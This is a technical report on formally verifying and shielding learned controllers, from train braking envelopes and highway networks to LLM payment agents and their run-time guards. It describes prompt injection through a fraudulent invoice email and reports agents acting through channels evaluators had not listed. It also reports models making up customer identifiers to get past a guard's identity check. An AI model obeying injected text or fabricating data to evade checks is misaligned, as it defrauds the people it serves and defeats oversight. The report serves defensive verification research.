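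In one of their models, the controller commands an acceleration u and the train's actual acceleration is g·u + d, where g and d are unknown. The shield keeps a lower bound g₁ on g and an upper bound d₁ on d. The train is then certain to brake at a rate of at least g₁B − d₁, and the invariant becomes

x + v²/(2(g₁B − d₁)) ≤ e

with g₁B − d₁ > 0. Suppose B = 2 and the shield starts with g₁ = 0.8 and d₁ = 0.3. The guaranteed rate is 1.3, and the train must allow 154 metres to stop from 20 metres per second. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.95 and 0.05, the rate rises to 1.85 and the distance falls to 108 metres.

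Feng's team require the invariant to be *monotonic*, meaning that tightening a bound can make the invariant easier to satisfy but never harder. Otherwise a new measurement could make a safe state unsafe, just as a new stopping point can. This condition means tighter bounds never need an admission test.

Another model describes a train on a track whose slope is unknown. The shield needs an upper bound on how strongly the slope pushes the train forward at its current position. It can calculate this bound from an earlier measurement by adding one margin for sensor noise and another for how much the slope may have changed since then. Because measurements contain random errors, each new bound has some chance of being wrong.

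Averaging more measurements reduces the margin needed for noise, but it includes measurements from further back, where the slope may have been different. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared, the slope's effect changes by at most 0.001 per metre, and the train takes a measurement every 20 metres. For an error probability of one in a million, the total margin is 0.48 metres per second squared with only the latest measurement, 0.24 with the average of the last nine, and more than 1 with the average of the last hundred.

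The train can learn how many measurements to combine and how much risk to take each time. It starts with a *safety budget*, the total probability of error that the designer accepts, and each new bound uses up part of it. With a budget of one in a thousand, the train can make a thousand updates, each with a one-in-a-million probability of error. When the budget runs out, the shield stops making statistical updates and keeps the bounds it has.

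The part that makes these choices must not have access to the measured values. If it did, it might measure the same slope ten times and keep only the most favourable result. For a similar reason, the shield can't reuse a measurement in a later cycle. Feng and colleagues prove that a run that follows these rules is safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the initial budget. The budgets add up over repeated training episodes, so 10,000 episodes with a budget of one in ten million each have a combined risk of at most 0.1%.

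They tested the method on four simulated tasks with *reinforcement learning*, in which a controller learns from rewards by trial and error:

- A train carries goods up and down the same hill.
- A train meets a new track in every episode.
- A robot with a lamp has to find a bridge across a river at night.
- An aircraft avoids another aircraft that may or may not follow standard avoidance rules.

The table shows the average scores after training and the average number of crashes during training over three runs:

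| Task | Score, no shield | Score, fixed shield | Score, adaptive shield | Training crashes, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 8.3 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 111 |
| New tracks, irregular slopes and little noise | 10.0 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 103 |
| New tracks, smooth slopes and more noise | 9.5 | 5.8 | 9.1 | 94 |
| River | 3.9 | −5.0 | 4.2 | 326 |
| Aircraft | 6.7 | 4.5 | 6.6 | 987 |

No shielded controller crashed, during training or afterwards. The adaptive shield recovered most of the performance that the fixed shield lost. With the fixed shield, the robot never learned to cross the river because the shield couldn't use the information from the lamp. Running the adaptive shield took at most 15% of the training time. The simulations satisfy the assumptions in the proofs, so the absence of crashes mainly confirms that the software works as intended. It doesn't show that real tracks or aircraft satisfy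 those assumptions.

### Unknown plants and unknown controllers

The proof needs bounds on g but not on θ, although both are unknown. θ affects only the action the controller proposes, which the shield can replace. g determines how the train responds after the shield acts, and no software can override that. Of the two, only better knowledge of g enlarges the envelope and lets the train run faster.

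A learned sensor raises the same problem as an unknown plant. If a neural network estimates the train's position from camera images, the shield uses the same wrong estimate as the controller. The shield could allow for the error if its limit were known. For example, if the position may be wrong by 5 metres and the speed by 1 metre per second, the train needs 147.5 metres to accelerate safely instead of 130.75. Such limits are hard to prove for images, so the taxiway monitor in the previous section checked the estimates themselves.

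### Proving in advance that a network stays in the envelope

Instead of checking every action as it happens, a developer can try to prove before deployment that a particular network never leaves the envelope. VerSAILLE, mentioned at the start of this report, does this by checking

Inv(x) → Mon(x, π(x))

for every state x. Inv is the loop invariant, and Mon is the check on actions that ModelPlex derives. For the train, the network must brake whenever the invariant holds and there is too little room to accelerate. This concerns a single decision, but the loop proof extends it to runs of any length. That avoids the growing errors of reachability analysis. If the stopping point e is one of the network's inputs, the check can cover every e, although changes to e during a journey still need the admission test.

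After retraining, the developer must repeat the network check, but the proof about the plant stays the same. A verified network needs no intervention at run time, which is useful where no obvious fallback action exists. The check can be difficult because braking distances involve squares and most network verifiers accept only linear requirements. VerSAILLE's developers built NCubeV, a tool that handles polynomials.

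Prebet and colleagues applied both approaches to a car on a single-lane highway. In their model, the car ahead or behind may have any acceleration within its limits. The controlled car may take up to T seconds to react, and its braking strength may vary between a minimum and a maximum. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the cars never collide. The limits are symbols, so the proof covers any manufacturer's values that satisfy a few basic constraints.

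The central condition assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as possible and the following car brakes only as hard as it certainly can. If both are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the front car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and the following car at 3, the front car stops in 90 metres and the following car in 150. The gap must then exceed 60 metres plus the length of a car and an allowance for reaction time.

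The team trained a network to brake, keep its speed or accelerate, and NCubeV found that it was unsafe. They then trained a smaller network, with more practice at dangerous moments such as sudden braking by the car in front. It had no crashes in 1,000 test runs with a braking front car, but it also failed verification:

| | Original network | Improved network |
|---|---|---|
| Regions of unsafe decisions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
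| Time to find them | 3.6 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Crashes when simulated, ordinary traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes when simulated, front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |

Each simulation started from a sample point in one of the unsafe regions. The two columns aren't directly comparable, because the check on the improved network covered up to five cars rather than two. But the improved network still crashes in thousands of situations that the 1,000 successful test runs missed.

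When the front car braked hard, the original network crashed in 99.6% of 1,000 runs that began in states from which safe driving was possible. Shielding, which checks each action at run time, eliminated the crashes and raised the average reward from 5.44 to 16.47. Replacing each rejected action with a fixed fallback scored the same as replacing it with the allowed action that the network ranked highest, which sometimes meant keeping the same speed instead of braking.

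### What if the plant model is wrong?

The highway study also shows how easily a model can differ from its surroundings. Its written specification described a brake command that always slows the car, but in the simulator's supplied configuration the command lowered a target speed instead. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would "brake" to a target of 15, and so speed up. A shield that used this command as its fallback would then have caused the danger it was meant to prevent. The team changed the configuration before training their networks.

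A few simulated crashes also happened even under emergency braking, which seemed to contradict the proof. They disappeared when the simulator calculated the cars' motion in smaller time steps, so the error was in the simulator rather than the proof.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) introduced *justified speculative control*, which adds a second check. After each action, it tests whether the plant moved as the model's equations allow. If so, the controller must choose its next action from the envelope. If not, it may choose any action, because the envelope is no longer proven safe and might exclude the action that would avoid a crash. The safety theorem applies only while the model is accurate.

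It isn't obvious that a learned controller should gain freedom when engineers understand the situation least. A designer could keep the fallback instead, though it would have no proof either. In the highway study, the mismatch was so common that this check would have switched the shield off in most states, so the team checked only whether each state satisfied the invariant.

Fulton and Platzer's experiments suggest that a shield can still help when its model is slightly wrong. They trained cruise controllers for 100,000 steps, then tested them from 12,848 starting states. When the model was accurate, the shielded controller never crashed, and the unshielded one crashed from 10,492 states. With a 5% chance of a sudden jump in the distance between the cars, the shielded controller crashed from 5 states and the unshielded one from 10,561. In a further test, shielded crashes rose to 41 when the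 chance of a jump was 50%. Rewarding the controller for returning to situations that fit the model reduced these crashes to 34. These are simple simulations with one kind of disturbance, and the theorem does not cover the disturbed runs.

A year later, Fulton and Platzer's *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* replaced the single model with a set of models, each with its own proof. The controller discards any model that its observations contradict, and may take only actions that are safe in all the remaining ones. Suppose the train's braking rate is 2 on dry rails and 1 on wet ones. While both are possible, a train moving at 20 metres per second needs 241 metres ahead of it to accelerate safely. Once the train has braked at a rate of 2, the controller can discard the wet-rail model, and 130.75 metres is enough.

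Engineers create the additional models with *verification-preserving model updates*, which change the equations, the control rules and the proof together. One update adds a disturbance to the equations, and another turns a stationary obstacle into a moving one. The controller can also favour actions that help distinguish the models. In a cruise-control test with an unknown error in the acceleration, the method had no safety violations. It avoided 204 more crashes than justified speculative control over 1,000 training episodes.

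The guarantee requires that the set include the true model from the start, that some action be safe in every remaining model, and that the true model not change. If it starts to rain after the train has discarded the wet-rail model, the proof no longer applies. Fulton and Platzer restore the full set when a task moves to a new stage, such as from a junction to a pedestrian crossing, but rain could start in the middle of a stage. Noisy measurements could also make the controller discard the true model. Adaptive shielding allows for noise by giving each bound a small probability of error.

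### Is the shielded controller too cautious, or useless?

Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, points out that shields limit a controller to options that engineers have thought of and verified. How much this restricts the controller depends on the envelope. The train's test is no stricter than its model requires. With 130 metres left, a full second of acceleration would make an overrun of 0.75 metres unavoidable. Most of the caution comes from offering only two actions and from assuming poor brakes. If the train could choose any acceleration, it could accelerate at about 0.93 metres per second squared in that position instead of braking. The adaptive shield's scores show that better bounds on the brakes would also help.

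Frequent corrections also make a train unpleasant to ride in, since it keeps switching between the controller's choices and full braking. Mitsch suggests using the shield's check during training. The controller earns more reward for actions that leave a larger safety margin, so it learns to stay inside the envelope and the shield rarely has to act.

It is harder to guarantee that the controller does anything useful. A train that never leaves the station satisfies the safety condition x ≤ e. Fulton and Platzer acknowledge that their cruise-control model allows a car to fall further and further behind the one in front. After 100,000 training steps, their shielded controller lost the lead car from 12,375 of the 12,848 starting states and followed it steadily from the other 473. The unshielded controller followed it steadily from only 72, mainly because it crashed so often.

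A shield can enforce some progress if its designer removes the option of doing nothing. Suppose each cycle lasts exactly one second, and the train must accelerate whenever it is travelling at less than 5 metres per second and the safety test allows it. From a standstill, the test allows acceleration if the train is at least 0.75 metres from a fixed stopping point, and one second of acceleration moves it half a metre. The train can't stop for good more than 0.75 metres away, so any controller will bring it to within that distance.

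This is a liveness proof of the kind described earlier, with the remaining distance as the quantity that keeps falling. It also makes the shield more dangerous if the model is incomplete. The original shield always allowed the train to brake, but the new one would make it leave the station with a passenger's coat caught in the door if the model didn't include the doors. Mitsch lists using liveness proofs to train controllers as an open challenge. Such a proof contains either a finite plan for reaching the goal or a measure of how close the system is to it. A controller could learn by imitating the plan or by earning rewards for improving the measure, but neither would guarantee that it reaches the goal.

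## Do these methods work for language models configured by text?

A *large language model* is a neural network that reads a text and gives a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or part of a word. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the response is complete. An *agent* built on such a model also has tools. If the response contains a request such as "pay Ada's Plumbing £400", the program running the model carries it out and adds the result to the text.

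This agent fits the formula u = π(x, c; θ). The learned parameters θ are the model's weights. The configured input c is the developer's instructions (the *system prompt*), company policies and tool descriptions. The state x includes earlier messages and tool results. Many companies rent access to a model over the internet, so the people who verify their agents can't see θ.

The model reads c and x as one text, so it does not reliably distinguish them. If an emailed invoice contains "Our account number has changed, so update your records", the model may follow it as an instruction, which means that anyone who can email the agent may be able to configure it.

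### Why text is harder to constrain than numbers

A single inequality is enough to check whether the train can accept a new stopping point, but nobody has a similar test for text. Verifiers can handle a continuous slider, which has infinitely many positions, because a range such as 0 to 3 describes the safe ones. Safe prompts don't form a range, since changing one word can reverse a prompt's meaning, as in "Pay invoices under £500 without approval" and "Pay no invoices under £500 without approval". This is a bigger obstacle than the number of possible prompts, even though a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. A verifier could use ranges for the numbers that represent tokens inside the network, but most points in those ranges don't correspond to any token.

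A developer could instead translate the text into logic and verify the translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes this translation step as the field's main bottleneck. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model, translated one benchmark's task descriptions into a formal planning language, 96.1% of its translations had valid syntax, but only 24.8% had the correct meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right in 34.2% of its translations.

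Newer models may make fewer translation errors, but the remaining ones are hard to notice. If a model translates "managers must approve payments over £500" into a rule about payments over £5,000, the proof can succeed even though the agent can still send £3,000 without approval.

### Letting the model output anything

Many proofs about agents avoid these problems by replacing the model with an unconstrained nondeterministic choice of the whole response y, written y := *. *AgentVerify* (Fang, 2026) places this choice inside a finite-state machine that describes the rest of the agent, with states such as "waiting for a human". *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) treats the model as an adversary and proves properties of the code that handles its requests.

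The proof then covers every model and every prompt, including prompts that a fraudster has altered. As with any free θ, the proof can use only what surrounds the learned part. In an agent, that is ordinary code that the developer controls, so it is often possible to prove something useful.

Suppose an agent pays a company's invoices. Managers record approvals on a separate screen that the agent can't operate, and each approval names a payee p and an amount a. The agent repeats these steps:

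1. The model outputs any text y.
2. The program checks whether y is a correctly formed payment request. If it isn't, the program pays nothing.
3. The program looks for an unused approval with the same payee and amount. If there is none, it refuses the request.
4. Otherwise, it marks the approval as used and sends the payment.

For each pair (p, a), let G be the number of approvals that managers have granted, F the number still unused, and S the number of payments sent. The invariant is

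S + F = G

All three numbers start at zero. A new approval adds 1 to both F and G. A payment requires F ≥ 1, then adds 1 to S and subtracts 1 from F. Nothing else changes them, so F always equals G − S. Since F is never negative, S can never exceed G, and every payment has its own approval. The proof doesn't depend on y, so the developer can change the model or rewrite its instructions without a new proof.

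Steps 3 and 4 must form one indivisible operation. If two copies of the agent find the same unused approval before either marks it as used, the company pays twice.

The proof also covers only the tools in its model, like any proof about a declared interface. If the agent has another tool that runs code, it might be able to edit the approval record directly. In several incidents in 2026, agents under test acted through channels that their evaluators had not listed.

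### Why the right person is harder

This method can't prove that the model pays the right person. Suppose a thief emails the agent a false account number for Ada's Plumbing. The model asks for approval to pay that account, a manager grants it, and the program sends the money. The invariant holds throughout, even though the thief is paid. A model checker that lets y take any value will find such a run once someone writes the requirement formally, but that is difficult because the program has no variable that records who the right person is.

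The developer can prove more by taking decisions away from the model. If the program accepts only account numbers from a supplier list, the developer can prove that "the agent pays only listed suppliers", though the model may still pick the wrong supplier. If the program copies the payee and amount from a purchase order, it can guarantee that they match the order. The model then controls only when payment is requested, and it may never request it. "The agent eventually pays every approved invoice" is therefore false for arbitrary model outputs, unless the program sends approved payments itself.

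Developers can also restrict which texts can influence a payment. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) presents a small programming language for agents that tracks where each piece of data came from, so sensitive tools can check its origin before they act. A payment tool could refuse any account number that came from an incoming email. An information-flow theorem, checked in the proof assistant Lean, covers every agent written in the language, even one that generates and runs its own code. Developers can therefore change both the prompt and the surrounding program without losing that guarantee.

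Proofs of this kind take effort, and *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* expects most skills to have only tests. It recommends formal proof for the few with serious consequences, such as those that make payments or change the structure of a database.

### Guards and unfinished tasks

Dantas and colleagues describe several systems that check the program around a model or its individual actions. These are the results that Dantas and colleagues report:

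| System | What it does | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| AgentProof | Checks a fixed workflow before deployment | 55% of 18 workflows failed a policy on human checkpoints |
| AgentSpec | Applies rules to each action at run time | Prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents |
| Agent-C | Stops the model from generating tool calls that break rules about the order of actions | GPT-5's compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% |
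| ProbGuard | Learns a Markov chain from recorded runs and predicts violations | Unsafe behaviour by household agents fell by 65%, and they completed 80.4% of tasks |

AgentProof checks workflows of up to 5,000 steps in under a second, and its results suggest that developers often leave out human checkpoints. But it works only if the possible steps are known in advance, and many agents choose their steps as they go. Run-time guards can handle those agents, but can't predict whether an allowed action will cause problems later. A fifth system, VeriGuard, combines the two approaches by proving properties of a policy program before deployment and then using that program as a monitor.

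Like a shield, a guard that only refuses actions can leave the task unfinished. In one study in the survey, guards blocked up to 94% of the rule-breaking actions of two models, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When a guard blocked a request, the model often made up a customer identifier to get past the identity check. The guard blocked that too, and the model tried again. The payment program above could get stuck in the same way, leaving the invoice unpaid while preventing any unapproved money from leaving the company.

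Agent-C, by contrast, increased usefulness. It makes the model generate a permitted alternative to a forbidden tool call, and GPT-5's task score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. The two studies used different models and methods, so this doesn't prove that alternatives solve the problem. The first study's models were also small (9 and 20 billion parameters) and might have completed few tasks safely even without a guard. The survey gives its lowest certainty grade to the first study's finding and to the claim of full compliance, and it doesn't grade the rise in GPT-5's score.

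The evidence for AgentVerify is also limited. Fang tested its analysis of recorded runs on 15 synthetic scenarios. The analysis classified 13 correctly, one more than a simpler method.

### Model checking one model's decisions

All these guards treat the model as a source of actions to restrict. To prove something about how a particular model behaves, one has to run it or inspect its probabilities. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, run it once in every state that it can reach. Their tool repeats this procedure:

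1. Describe the current state in a text prompt.
2. Give the prompt to the language model and read an action from its response.
3. Add every state that could follow that action, with its probability.
4. Continue until there are no new states, then use the model checker Storm to calculate the probability of failure.

They tested five small models on three simple tasks. In the first, a taxi must not run out of fuel. In the second, an agent crosses a frozen lake with four holes and moves in the chosen direction only a third of the time, slipping sideways otherwise. In the third, a trader must avoid bankruptcy. The table gives the probability of failure, with a controller trained by reinforcement learning for comparison:

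| Controller | Taxi out of fuel | Fall into the lake | Bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0% | 98% | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | 97% | 15% |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0% | 18% | 0% |

Mistral's perfect score on the lake is misleading because the agent never reached the goal. It reached only four cells, and the goal is six moves from the start. Always choosing "up" and slipping along the top row, which has no holes, produces exactly these four states and ten transitions. The taxi prompt has a similar problem, because it tells the model to reach the petrol station and doesn't mention passengers.

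These probabilities are exact for the modelled task, but only under narrow conditions. The researchers fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same response, and each prompt described only the current state. Most agents, however, keep a record of earlier messages. If the prompt includes that record, every different history becomes a separate state.

The tool must start again after any change to the prompt's wording. On the lake task, checking one wording took 14 seconds or less for most of the models, so a developer could check a thousand wordings in under four hours. Checking a single wording took more than four hours for DeepSeek-R1, which generates a long chain of reasoning before each answer.

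### Bounds on a single response

Language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many responses. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a response to a given prompt meets a requirement. A separate program, called an oracle, checks whether each complete response meets it.

Suppose the model must answer with the name of the approved payee, "Ada":

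1. The first run of the network gives "Ada" a probability of 0.7, "Bob" 0.2 and all other tokens 0.1 in total. No response is complete, so the bounds are 0 and 1.
2. BEAVER extends the most likely text, "Ada". The response ends there with probability 0.9. This correct response has a total probability of 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, which becomes the lower bound.
3. BEAVER then extends "Bob", which also ends there with probability 0.9. This wrong response has a probability of 0.18, so the upper bound falls to 0.82.

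If the developer requires a probability of at least 0.9, the prompt has already failed. The bounds are correct no matter when the search stops, because BEAVER counts all unexplored text as right in the upper bound and wrong in the lower one.

A 2026 revision of the study covers five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and tests for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. A prompt counts as risky if the probability of an acceptable response is certainly below 0.9. Of 300 toxicity prompts for Gemma 3 12B, BEAVER classified 281 as risky and one as safe, and left 18 undecided. A method that sampled complete responses found only 52 risky prompts. Sampling generates a full response each time, and a repeated response adds no information, whereas BEAVER reuses the beginnings that responses share.

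BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt for code and toxicity, but responses could be no longer than 32 tokens, which is enough for a short payment request but not a long report. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, so it suits models with public weights and developers who check their own models. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the oracle. If a toxicity classifier misses an insult, the response counts as acceptable.

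### Verifying a plan instead of the model

A developer can also ask a language model for a plan, turn the plan into a small program, and run that program instead of the model. Yang, Neary and Topcu (2024) did this with GPT-4 in *Multimodal Pretrained Models for Verifiable Sequential Decision-Making*. GPT-4's plan for crossing a road was to approach the crossing, wait for a green light and then cross. The researchers also asked it for the conditions before and after each action. Their software converted the answers into a finite automaton, and a model checker confirmed that the automaton never crosses unless the light is green.

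GPT-4's weights don't matter once the automaton is running, but a second learned model, a vision model, still has to recognise the traffic light in camera images. The automaton waits when the vision model's confidence score is between 0.2 and 0.45. In one image, the vision model mistook a red light for a green one, but its score was 0.4, so the automaton didn't cross.

On a set of driving images, the vision model's judgements outside the uncertain range were correct at least 97.5% of the time. For N judgements, the researchers give a lower bound of 0.975ᴺ on the probability of safety, which is about 88% for five judgements and less than 50% for 28. The bound assumes that errors are independent and that the street resembles the test images. The researchers also applied the 97.5% figure to a robot arm that sorts coloured blocks, although accuracy on driving images is a poor guide to how well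 the model recognises blocks.

The proof would not apply to a language model that wrote the same plan and then chose its own actions, because those actions might not follow the plan. In BEAVER's experiments with two reasoning models, Wadhwa and colleagues selected chains of reasoning that contained a secure draft of some code, then examined the final answers that could follow. For 22% of these chains in one model and 49% in the other, the probability of insecure code in the answer was above 10%.

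### When the prompt changes

The proof about approved payments and the LLMbda theorem remain valid after any change to the prompt. Guarantees based on a particular model's responses depend on the prompt's wording. A new prompt may lead GPT-4 to propose a different plan, which needs its own automaton and proof. BEAVER also has to calculate new bounds when the prompt changes.

Wadhwa and colleagues covered many prompts at once by combining ordinary requests with random system prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. From 300 samples, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the combinations in the email test were risky for every model. As with the tests on residents' sliders, this result doesn't apply to users who choose their prompts differently.

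Agents are even harder to verify because every message and tool result changes the text the model reads next, so a bound on the first response doesn't cover the second. At two minutes per response, checking one recorded 50-step task would take 100 minutes, and the check wouldn't cover the texts that would follow from a different search result at step three.

*AgentGuard* (2025) instead learns a probabilistic model of the agent's behaviour while the agent runs, and repeatedly uses a model checker to estimate quantities such as the probability of failure. This avoids checking every text in advance. But the estimates come from past behaviour, so they will still describe the old agent after the prompt is rewritten, until enough new observations arrive.
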